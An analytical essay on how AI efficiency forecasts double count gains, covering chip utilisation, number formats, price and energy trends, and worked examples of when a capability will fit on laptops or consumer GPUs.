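Double counting starts with gains that could be classed as either hardware or software. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, splits efficiency into four factors: silicon, number format, architecture, and systems (the software that schedules the work and keeps chips busy). Lu warns that the four interact strongly, and that a measured doubling rate is the combined result of all of them. Silicon is clearly hardware and architecture is clearly software, but number format and systems could be classed as either, and Byrnes's two examples of double counting come from these two factors.

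### Chips that run below their peak speed

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. In the first example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, utilisation drops from 60% to 40% after an expansion and then recovers. Invented chip numbers make the accounting easier to follow.

| Stage (invented cluster) | Chips | Utilisation | Working equivalent of |
|---|---|---|---|
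| Before the expansion | 1,000 | 60% | 600 chips at peak |
| After the expansion | 2,000 | 40% | 800 chips at peak |
| After the software work | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 chips at peak |

Useful compute doubles. A forecaster can record this as twice the chips at the same utilisation, or as 1.33x from added chips and 1.5x from software. Multiplying 2x by 1.5x counts the software gain twice and gives 3x, which would require 2,000 chips running at 90% utilisation.

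Byrnes would put the whole gain under "more compute". That seems the practical choice, because outsiders can sometimes estimate how many chips a company has but would rarely see a temporary dip in utilisation.

A commenter on his post collected utilisation figures for large training runs:

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
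| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest utilisation figure is only 1.8 times the lowest, and the rise from 30% in 2019 to 39% in 2025 is about 4% a year. Much of the engineering work in those years went into keeping utilisation from falling as clusters grew. The commenter disclosed that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the comment, so the figures need checking against the original reports. Byrnes accepted the figures and revised his post.

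Utilisation also depends on which peak speed it is measured against, and Lu points out that manufacturers' peak figures change with the number format. The commenter's 39% for Llama 4 is relative to the 16-bit peak. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice as high, so a run at the same speed in 8-bit arithmetic would reach about 20% of that peak. A forecaster who measures chip growth by 8-bit peaks has to use the 20% figure.

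### What Amodei's 4x a year contains

Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI companies keep finding "compute multipliers", improvements that give the same result for less money. Most are small, around 1.2x, and a few reach 10x. He cited a 2020 estimate from his team of about 1.68x a year and guessed that the rate was now perhaps 4x a year.

Byrnes finds this hard to believe. At 4x a year, seven years of work on language models would give a gain of about 16,000x. He considers a more modest reading fair, with a gain of at least 3,000x, or 3.1x a year. He estimates that better architectures and training methods have given perhaps 10x since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself. That leaves 300x for better data, longer contexts and optimisation. Gains from optimisation are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%. He concludes that if optimisation explains much of the total, the total must include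 a lot of double counting of the kind in his examples.

The heading over this argument ends in a question mark, and he writes that he remains confused and would welcome another explanation.

Commenters offered several explanations that would each leave less for double counting to explain. One pointed out that Amodei's 4x was a guess about the current rate, not an average over seven years, and that more researchers now work on the problem. Another would not be surprised if progress had sped up considerably since 2020. A third had always assumed that compute multipliers included better data, though Byrnes doubts this because of Amodei's wording. One commenter also agreed that hardware and software are very hard to separate, because engineers have to optimise the software again for every new chip.

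The 4x can also be read more simply, as a single total that includes both efficiency and hardware. Amodei says that new hardware has the same effect as better algorithms, and that the 1.68x "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". He gives the 4x in the next sentence. On this reading, the 4x need not count anything twice, but a forecaster who multiplied it by a chip trend of 1.4x a year would get 5.6x and count the hardware gains twice. Since the wording allows either reading, the 4x is a poor choice for the software column.

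Byrnes's check of his account is more useful because it starts from a measured total. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent open project called nanochat matches it for $73, a fall of about 600x in seven years. He suggests 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so their agreement with the total doesn't support the split. Dividing the total by the 6x hardware trend leaves 100x, or 1.9x a year, for everything else. That 100x probably still includes some hardware gain, because peak speed per dollar can miss ways in which newer chips suit Transformers better.

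### Number formats and Nvidia's 1,000x

Byrnes's second example includes a 1.3x saving from a new chip's low-bit arithmetic. Whether this saving counts as hardware or software progress depends on the hardware trend the forecaster uses. A trend that compares chips at their fastest number format already includes the saving, but one that compares every chip at 16 bits leaves it out, so it then belongs under software. Counting it as both would turn the 1.3x into 1.69x.

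A hardware trend based on each chip's fastest number format can also overstate what users gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new chip does twice as many low-precision operations per dollar, but the service's costs still fall by only 1.3x. If the hardware column lists 2x, the software column has to list 0.65x for the two to multiply to 1.3x.

Nvidia's best-known hardware trend compares chips, each at its fastest number format. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a 1,000x improvement in single-GPU inference performance over a decade. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by the company's chief scientist, Dally (2023), shows peak speed rising from 3.94 trillion operations a second for the K20X to 4,000 trillion for the H100, and breaks the gain down as follows.

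| Source of the gain | Factor | Software gain it can duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32-bit to 8-bit | about 16x | Quantization |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5x | None of the six techniques |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | about 2.5x | None of the six techniques |
| Sparsity | about 2x | Pruning |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000x. Cutting the bits to a quarter can give 16x because the energy used by a multiplication falls much faster than the number of bits. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2. Complex instructions help because fetching and preparing an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, whether it triggers 1.5 picojoules of arithmetic or 160.

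Number formats and sparsity account for 32x of the total, and a model has to be quantized and pruned to benefit from them. Without them, the gain over ten years is about 31x, or 1.4x a year instead of 2x. A forecaster who uses 2x for chips and then adds the faster arithmetic from 8-bit quantization, or the speedup from pruning, as a separate software gain counts it twice.

The sparsity factor is mostly theoretical for language models because it requires removing two of every four weights, which nearly doubled LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity in tests by Harma's team. For a model without that pattern, the H100's 8-bit peak is 2,000 trillion operations a second, not 4,000.

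Some quantization gains fall outside the 32x. The breakdown covers arithmetic speed down to 8 bits, so it leaves out the memory that smaller weights save and any speedup from formats below 8 bits. Later versions of the trend may include some of that speedup. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a web summary of a talk, reports that Dally now puts the gain at 5,000x over 12 years and includes formats down to 4 bits. The summary is second-hand, but anyone who uses the newer figure should assume it already includes 4-bit arithmetic.

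Dally's 2023 slides also contain a hardware comparison that includes software gains. In MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for training, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was in its first results two and a half years earlier. But over that time, better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximums come from the same test, the new chip contributed 6.7 / 2.5, or about 2.7x. Multiplying the 6.7x by the 2.5x would count the software gains twice.

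#### Six "independent" factors

A list of factors can lead to this mistake even before anyone assigns numbers to them. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years and credits "a number of independent factors": cheaper chip performance, quantization, software optimisation, smaller models, better instruction tuning, and competition between companies that host open models.

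These factors overlap in several places. Appenzeller expects at least 4x from 4-bit formats on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, partly because the arithmetic units are simpler, so the gain is as much a chip gain as a software one. Quantization and bandwidth-saving software can both reduce the same memory reads. Better instruction tuning can be one reason a smaller model reaches the score.

Appenzeller defines the chip gain as applying to "the same operations", which would exclude changes in number format. He never multiplies the gains on his list, and his 10x a year comes from observed prices. A reader who put Nvidia's 2x a year on the first line and then added the speed of low-precision arithmetic on the second would count that speed twice.

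### Density combined with cheaper chips

Xiao and colleagues combine a software trend and a hardware trend in a sounder way. Capability density doubles every 3.3 months in their data. They take from other research that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every 2.1 years. To combine two doubling times, the forecaster adds the doublings per day:

1 / T = 1 / T₁ + 1 / T₂ = 1/99 + 1/767 ≈ 1/88

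The effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run therefore doubles about every 88 days. That is growth of about 17x a year, which is 12x from density multiplied by 1.4x from chips. The 88-day figure uses the same rounded slope as the 3.3-month doubling time for density, and the unrounded slope gives 84 days.

Combining the two trends adds no double counting because density is based on parameter counts and the chip trend on computation per dollar, so neither should include the other. Any doubts about the density estimate also apply to the combined result.

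A forecaster can count quantization's speed gain on top of the chip trend only if that trend holds the number format fixed. Xiao's team describes the trend only as the computation power of chips at the same price. It doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 1.39x a year, almost the same as the 1.41x left in Nvidia's trend after removing number formats and sparsity. This is weak evidence of a fixed format, because Nvidia's figure is per chip and the other is per dollar. Until the forecaster has confirmed the format in the original chip data, it is safer to leave out any extra speed from low-precision arithmetic. Memory savings from quantization can still count once in a forecast of bytes.

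Xiao and colleagues use the result to suggest that capable models will soon run on phones and PCs, but the chip trend in computation per dollar doesn't determine how much memory a phone has. If memory keeps a model from running, the forecast should join the shrink rate in bytes to a trend in device memory.

The team also tracks the price of models that outperform GPT-3.5. It fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of 267, halving roughly every 2.6 months. This is slightly faster than the 88-day combination. The team says prices fell faster than density rose because serving software improved. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins could also explain part of the difference, and a forecaster who multiplied this price trend by a chip trend would count chip improvements twice.

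### Taking a price decline apart

Gundlach and colleagues start from prices and remove competition and hardware. They multiply the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token price at the time, then fit

ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × t

The transformed score is the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100%. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

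| Step | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All such models | 5.3x a year | 11.7x a year |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| After dividing by 1.43 for hardware | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| 90% interval for the last line | 1.5–6.8x | 1.4–7.9x |

#### Removing competition

The step from the first line to the second is meant to remove the effect of competition on prices. A company that owns a closed model can charge well above cost and cut its margin later. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay near the cost of running it. Dividing the first line by the second gives a rough competition effect of 1.15x a year on science and 2.5x on mathematics. Market pressure on the same companies is unlikely to differ that much between two benchmarks, so these factors probably contain a lot of noise.

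Open-weight prices can also include margins. A constant margin cancels out of a rate, but if hosts cut their markup from 50% to 20% of cost in a year (invented figures), prices would fall 1.25x without any technical progress. When Gundlach and colleagues published an earlier version of this work, a commenter said that some hosts set prices for fast replies and that small hosts may charge more to signal quality. The researchers use the cheapest host to limit both effects.

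#### Removing hardware

The hardware step seems to contain a small error. The later paper's appendix assumes chip costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. But the title of its Epoch AI source refers to performance per dollar *rising* by around 30% a year, and Byrnes also reads it that way. That rise is a factor of 1.3, which lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead leaves 3.5x on science and 3.6x on mathematics. The difference is small compared with the intervals, but it helps explain why the rounded 1.3x and 3x used earlier multiply to 3.9x rather than the measured 4.6x. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about hardware, since the paper divides both ends by 1.43.

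Whether to divide by a hardware trend depends on the dates of the prices. The later paper uses historical prices, which reflect older chips at the start of the period than at the end. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier post used the prices of old and new models at roughly the same date, when hosts could run all of them on current chips. Those estimates, from about 3x to 12x a year for open models, therefore need no hardware adjustment. Dividing them by a chip trend would remove the hardware gain twice.

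#### What remains

The remaining 3x depends heavily on which models the regression includes. With all open-weight models instead of only the record-setters, the science benchmark gives 1.2x a year before the hardware step and 0.85x after it, so the software column would show a loss. The record-setters are the right models to use for a net rate, but they provide only 35 price points for science and 30 for mathematics.

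The rate also changes with the capability level. Among models of all licences, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x for the lowest band. Dividing the 1.7x by 1.3 for hardware leaves 1.3x for software and competition together. The 3x may therefore be too high for forecasting the cost of a basic model and needs checking first.

Gundlach and colleagues support their 3x estimate by comparing it with an energy study that found a 3.1x gain from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, it is about 1.8x a year, which is much closer to their result for the weakest models than to their main estimate.

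The remainder can also include the effect of larger training budgets. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that prices fall partly because developers spend extra training compute on making models cheaper, through distillation and longer training. It cites an estimate that cutting a model's running compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Neither adjustment in the table removes this effect. Forecasters can still use the 3x to project running costs, but adding larger training budgets for small models as a separate cause would then count the same gain twice.

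### Energy per Gemini prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports, based on Google's own machines, that the energy used by the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33x between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper attributes 23x to model improvements and 1.4x to better use of machines. These multiply to 32.2x, and rounding can account for the difference from 33x.

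They attribute the 33x to software efficiencies, but they also list Google's custom chips among the likely contributors to lower emissions. The two factors already account for the whole reduction, so any gain from newer chips was either small or is included in the 23x. Multiplying the 33x by a chip-efficiency trend could therefore count the chips twice. Smaller models also contribute to both factors, because they let Google serve larger batches and so use its machines better.

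The paper's carbon figures include a factor that applies to only part of the total. Google's electricity became 1.4 times cleaner over the same year, and 33 × 1.4 is about 46x, but total emissions per prompt fell 44x because cleaner electricity doesn't reduce emissions from manufacturing the machines. Electricity emissions fell 47x, to 0.023 grams per prompt, and the rest fell 36x, to 0.010 grams. These figures imply that the total fell from about 1.44 grams to 0.033, which matches the reported 44x.

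A more serious problem for a forecaster is that the method doesn't hold capability fixed. Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt, and report that model's average. An invented case with two unchanging models shows how far this can move:

| Invented case | Prompts to large model (2 Wh each) | Prompts to small model (0.1 Wh each) | Median | Mean |
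|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 40% | 2 Wh | 1.24 Wh |
| Second year | 40% | 60% | 0.1 Wh | 0.86 Wh |

The median falls 20x and the mean 1.4x, although neither model has become more efficient. The researchers chose the median so that a few prompts that use a lot of energy wouldn't distort the typical figure, which is reasonable for an environmental report. But Google may have moved many prompts to smaller models during the year, and the 33x would include that shift even if the answers got worse.

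## Build the forecast and check it for double-counting

Suppose a capability currently needs a model with 200 billion parameters, whose weights take up 400 GB at 16 bits each. A forecaster wants to know when a model with the same capability will need only 16 GB for its weights, a 25-fold cut. Every number in this forecast is invented. The wait depends on a yearly rate and on any one-off gains:

years = ln(required cut / one-off gains) / ln(yearly rate)

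A forecaster who carelessly multiplies all six yearly factors gets 35x a year and predicts a wait of ln 25 / ln 35 years, or 11 months. Checking the same six factors for double-counting raises the estimate to about 21 months.

| Entry (invented forecast) | Careless forecaster | Careful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters for the same score | 3x a year | 3x a year |
| Quantization | 2x a year | 3.5x, once |
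| Sparsity | 1.5x a year | No extra credit |
| Redesigned attention | 1.3x a year | No extra credit |
| Speculative decoding | 1.5x a year | No extra credit |
| Reasoning | 2x a year | No extra credit |
| Total | 35x a year | 3x a year, and 3.5x once |
| Wait for a 25-fold cut | 11 months | 21 months |

### Why four entries get no extra credit

The 3x a year comes from tracking the smallest model, in parameters, that had reached the capability by each date. The record-setting models include reasoning models, so the trend already includes any reduction in size that came from reasoning. It also includes reductions from pruning. Using a mixture of experts doesn't reduce the parameter count, because the model still has to store every expert.

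Speculative decoding saves time, not memory, and redesigned attention shrinks the KV cache, which the target doesn't cover.

That last exclusion depends on how the forecaster words the target. If the 16 GB must hold both the weights and a 4 GB cache, the weights have to fit in 12 GB and the wait grows to 25 months. A new attention design that cut the cache to 1 GB would reduce the wait to 22 months. The forecaster should enter this as 3 GB saved rather than as a factor of 1.3 a year, because an annual factor would keep shrinking the weights, which attention redesign doesn't affect.

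The forecast counts quantization as a separate gain because a trend in parameter count can't include it. The gain is 3.5x instead of 4x because in this example the 4-bit model needs 14% more parameters to recover its old score. As a check, the trend reduces 200 billion parameters to about 28 billion after 21 months. Adding 14% brings that to 32 billion, which take up 16 GB at half a byte each.

A forecaster could remove the other four entries, leave quantization at 2x a year, and still get almost the same date. The rate would be 6x a year and the wait 22 months. The dates nearly match because, for this target, 2x a year happens to compound to about 3.5x over the wait. For a cut to 4 GB, the 6x rate gives 31 months and the careful method gives 37. The 31-month figure holds only if weights can be reduced to 2.7 bits by then with no loss of quality.

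### The trend matters most

| Yearly fall in parameters | Wait, with 3.5x from quantization |
|---|---|
| 1.6x | 50 months |
| 2x | 34 months |
| 3x | 21 months |
| 6x | 13 months |
| 12x | 9 months |

The published estimates cover this whole range. The three converted training-compute estimates are 1.6x, 2.4x and 4x, and the Densing Law gives at least 12x. At 12x, the careful method gives an earlier date than the careless forecaster's 11 months, so an early date doesn't prove double counting.

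These four rates are alternative estimates of roughly the same thing, so a forecaster who wants to use them all should average them on a log scale, not multiply them. The average is about 2.5x a year for the three training-compute estimates and 3.7x with the Densing Law included, which gives waits of 26 and 18 months respectively.

Averaging the estimates is reasonable only if they measure the same thing and treat distilled models the same way. The estimates also share many models and tests, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. If the forecaster raises the average to account for something the estimates leave out, it has to be missing from all of them. Otherwise, the adjustment counts it twice for the estimates that already include it.

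### Ceilings on one-off gains

Quantization can probably double a 4-bit model's quality per gigabyte only twice more, because two doublings would take it to the likely floor of 1 bit per weight. The blog post *Local Models Within Reach* claims that every generation of quantization research "effectively doubles the quality-per-gigabyte" of an existing model, which may describe some recent steps well but will soon fail as a general rule.

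A forecast can count only the gain still available from the starting model. If the model's weights already take 4 bits each, the entry for moving to 4 bits is 1x, however much quantization saved in the past. If they take 16 bits, the forecaster can also consider formats smaller than 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most of its weights in about 2 bits and the more sensitive ones in 8. Its 284 billion parameters fit in 80.8 GB, an average of 2.3 bits each. If such a format gave a hypothetical 5.5x gain after accounting for lost quality, the wait in the worked forecast would fall from 21 months to about 17. The next forecast couldn't count that gain again.

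The timing of a one-off gain doesn't change the forecast, as long as the gain arrives within the 21 months. If good 4-bit software were 6 months away, the forecast would still be 21 months. If it were 24 months away, the forecast would be 24 months, because the trend alone would have cut the parameters by only 9x by then.

The trend can also have a ceiling, though nobody knows where it is. It may reach that ceiling sooner for obscure facts than for mathematics or programming.

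### Errors that move together

In the worked forecast, quantization could give a gain of anywhere from 3x to 4x, but that difference shortens the forecast only from 23 months to 20. The trend could be anywhere from 2x to 6x a year. With the worst values for both, the forecast is 37 months, and with the best it is 12.

That range may be too wide. If models are shrinking quickly because developers train them on much more text, they may also lose more quality when quantized, although the evidence for this is disputed. A trend of 6x would then tend to come with a quantization gain of 3x, and a trend of 2x with a gain of 4x, which would narrow the range to 14 to 32 months.

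The errors in a list of separate gains can also reinforce each other. Suppose two gains, A and B, each have an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.4 in natural logarithms. The uncertainty of their product depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors:

variance of ln(A × B) = 0.4² + 0.4² + 2 × ρ × 0.4 × 0.4

| Correlation (invented case) | 90% range around the central estimate |
|---|---|
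| −0.8 | divide or multiply by 1.5 |
| 0 | divide or multiply by 2.5 |
| 0.8 | divide or multiply by 3.5 |

The errors in the two estimated gains are likely to be positively correlated if researchers measured both gains on the same benchmark and newer models had seen some of its questions, because that exposure would inflate both estimates. The product of the two gains is then probably too high, and its error range is too narrow if the forecaster treats the errors as independent.

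Errors in the estimates of individual gains are negatively correlated when the total is well measured and only the split is in doubt. If distillation and better data together made a model 4 times smaller, overestimating one gain means underestimating the other, and the 4x total hardly changes. This is another reason to estimate the total first.

### Trying the method on past years

A forecaster can test a method by using only what was known at a past date to predict something that has since happened. The laptop series allows a small test of this kind because it lists file sizes as well as scores.

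OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, scores 33 on the Artificial Analysis index and takes up 63 GB. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 with a 15 GB file. Both files use a little over 4 bits per weight, so quantization explains almost none of the difference in size. The memory needed to score at least 33 fell 4.2x in about 8 months, a rate of 8.6x a year.

| Method, starting from 63 GB in August 2025 | Prediction for April 2026 |
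|---|---|
| 3x a year | 30 GB |
| 6x a year | 19 GB |
| 35x a year | 6 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB |

The careless rate was much too fast, and part of the cut it predicted would have come from quantizing a model that already had 4-bit weights. But the careful forecast of 3x a year was too slow.

Two models are too few to show how much too slow the estimate is. The series includes only the highest-scoring model at each date, so a smaller one may already have scored 33 in August 2025. Also, gpt-oss-120B is a mixture of experts that uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. Its designers accepted a large file in return for speed. Qwen3.6 27B is dense and has to read all its weights for every token, so part of the 4.2x comes from giving up speed to save memory. On the other hand, Qwen scores 13 points above the required 33, and a model that scored only 33 might be even smaller.

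A proper test would repeat this for many dates and several capability levels and record how far each prediction missed. The spread of those misses shows the forecast's uncertainty better than the interval around a fitted line does, because it also reflects changes in the trend.

### When to count a gain separately

Quantization has its own entry because the trend was measured in parameters. Any other gain that the trend's data leave out can be added in the same way. For example, the target might be whatever fits on a $1,000 laptop, and the memory of such laptops might grow by 1.2x a year (an invented rate). The shrink rate describes models and doesn't include growth in laptop memory, so the forecaster could multiply 3x by 1.2x and get 18 months instead of 21.

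Separate gains are also the right figures to use when engineering a single system. Suppose an engineer has to run a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 16 GB free. The weights take 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. A draft model for speculative decoding would take another 1 GB and leave no room for the cache. A yearly trend doesn't help, because the model is fixed and the engineer has to choose which techniques to use. The engineer can use the separate gains to decide which techniques to try, then test them together on that laptop to make the final choice.

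#### Removing an overlap that isn't there

A forecaster who distrusts long lists of gains may leave out real ones. In the worked forecast, giving quantization no credit produces a wait of 35 months, which is nearly 14 months too long. That error is larger than the careless forecaster's, whose forecast was about 11 months too early.

Discounting a jointly measured gain is a less obvious version of this mistake. If the 3.5x came from testing a finished 4-bit model, it already reflects the lost quality, so reducing it again "for overlap" counts that loss twice. Some pairs of techniques also produce a combined gain larger than the product of their separate gains, as when two memory savings together let a model fit on one chip instead of two.

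The forecaster can also miss a real acceleration. If the trend ran at 3x for the first year and 6x after that, the wait would be 18 months. In the laptop series, the best scores were 10 in May 2024, 16 in October 2024 and 14 in March 2025 (which should have been 16, since the October model was still available). A forecast that extended that flat stretch would have missed the jump to 33 in October 2025, which the article attributes to mixtures of experts. Fitting the older and newer halves of a trend separately can reveal a faster recent rate, which is worth taking seriously if models from several developers support it.

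### A checklist for published forecasts

1. What resource does the forecast cover, for which capability, and from what baseline?
2. What does each trend already include?
3. Which gains are one-off, and how much of each is left?
4. Did anyone measure the gains together?
5. Does the forecast count hardware, number formats and prices only once?
6. Would the method have worked in past years?

#### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

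*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), is a well-known forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He counts orders of magnitude (factors of 10) of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
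| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Sum | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

He also describes a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which includes step-by-step reasoning, training on human feedback, tools and longer contexts. He considers these gains very large but hard to put on the same scale, so he leaves them out of the sum.

His figures are for training compute, and half of the growth comes from larger budgets, which make the best models better but don't reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. Only the algorithmic part, half an order of magnitude or 3.2x a year, resembles a net rate. Under the square-root rule, it corresponds to about 1.8x a year in parameters, and the wait in the worked forecast would be 41 months. Someone who mistook his full 10x a year for a shrink rate would get 10 months.

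One reply, *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, asks whether counting both algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling is double counting, since step-by-step reasoning and human feedback might explain some of the measured algorithmic gains. Aschenbrenner's sum mostly avoids this problem because he takes his rate for language models from Epoch AI's study of pretraining, which excludes those techniques, and he leaves them out of the sum too.

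The reply's concern applies better to some of Aschenbrenner's supporting evidence. He estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by nearly three orders of magnitude in under two years. It fell 20x from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 and 30x from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which multiply to 600x, and he rounds this up to 1,000x. The two steps don't overlap, because the second starts where the first ended. But the first came largely from no longer needing 64 attempts per problem, and the second is based on list prices, which also reflect chips and profit margins. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that efficiency gains in running a model may not match those in training one.

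Readers can easily introduce an overlap that he avoided. The same reply treats unhobbling as a third factor in effective compute and puts it at about two orders of magnitude. Adding those two to his five would require a common scale, which the evidence doesn't provide. For example, he credits step-by-step reasoning with a gain of more than 10x on mathematics and reasoning problems, and human feedback with a gain of more than 100x as measured by human raters' preferences. Those gains can't be multiplied into 1,000x, because no single task showed both.

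A forecaster could also count longer context twice, because Aschenbrenner lists it under unhobbling but also calls it "effectively a large compute efficiency gain". He treats the move to 8-bit number formats as a hardware gain, so a forecaster who uses his hardware trend would count faster low-precision arithmetic twice by also adding it as a software gain.

He is more careful about ceilings than many forecasters. An addendum describes the current decade as a period of one-time gains. Spending can't grow much beyond a trillion-dollar cluster, chips will eventually be fully specialised for AI, and research staff can't multiply forever. He expects progress to be several times slower after the early 2030s if these gains run out first. This doesn't reduce his estimate for 2027, but it rules out extending the same trend to 2040.

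*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a later scorecard, calls his framework "unusually well calibrated". Several of his dated predictions came true. He expected the GPQA science benchmark to be solved within a model generation or two. The best score was about 60% when he wrote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026. But it used extended reasoning, which is one of the gains he left out of the sum. The result supports his general expectation of fast progress, but it is weak evidence about whether effective compute grew by five orders of magnitude or how much of that growth came from algorithms.

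#### Frontier capability on a laptop

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder estimates when a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. He gives dates for several capability levels and several amounts of memory, from what a $1,000 laptop has today to what $5,000 buys. He measures capability by benchmark score, mainly on the Artificial Analysis index. This is a good specification because it fixes both the memory and the score.

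He also keeps hardware out of the forecast, so it can't count better chips twice. He calls this conservative, but it may be less so than it sounds, because in the laptop series the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB of memory through three generations of chips. Memory bandwidth rose by about 50%, which makes a model faster but doesn't help it fit. If cheap laptops follow the same pattern, leaving out hardware barely changes the forecast.

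Like efficiency gains, time lags can overlap. Pateder assumes that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4 months on benchmarks, and that laptop-sized models trail further behind. The laptop models' lag, if measured from the closed frontier, already includes those 4 months, so adding them again would make the forecast date too late. He expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, which can be added because benchmark scores don't include that delay.

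For anyone reusing his dates, the main thing to check is whether the size trend behind them follows parameter counts or 4-bit files.

The growth rate in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* can't replace a forecast like Pateder's, because index points aren't efficiency factors. The article extends its 10.7-month doubling time for another year and gets a score of about 75 by May 2027. But doubling every 10.7 months would raise the score from 47 to about 102 in a year, which is above the maximum if the index runs to 100.

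The top entry, DeepSeek V4 Flash, leads Qwen3.6 27B by 47 to 46 but needs 5.4 times the memory. Both scores come from full-precision versions. The article estimates that 4-bit storage typically lowers a dense model's score by 1 to 3 points and that DeepSeek's 2-bit mix lowers its score by slightly more, so Qwen could easily score higher on the laptop itself.

A forecast for desktop computers also leaves part of its baseline unstated. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, will match the large open model GLM 5.2 within roughly 18 months. Suppose the large model's weights take 400 GB (an invented size), so fitting them into 32 GB requires a 12.5x cut. If those weights are already in 4 bits, the whole cut has to come from reducing the number of parameters, which must fall by 5.4x a year. If they are in 16 bits, quantization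 supplies 3.5x and the number of parameters needs to fall by only 2.3x a year. Osman calls his forecast conservative in the talk's transcript, published by AI Engineer, and that is easier to believe if the required reduction in parameters is 2.3x a year rather than 5.4x.
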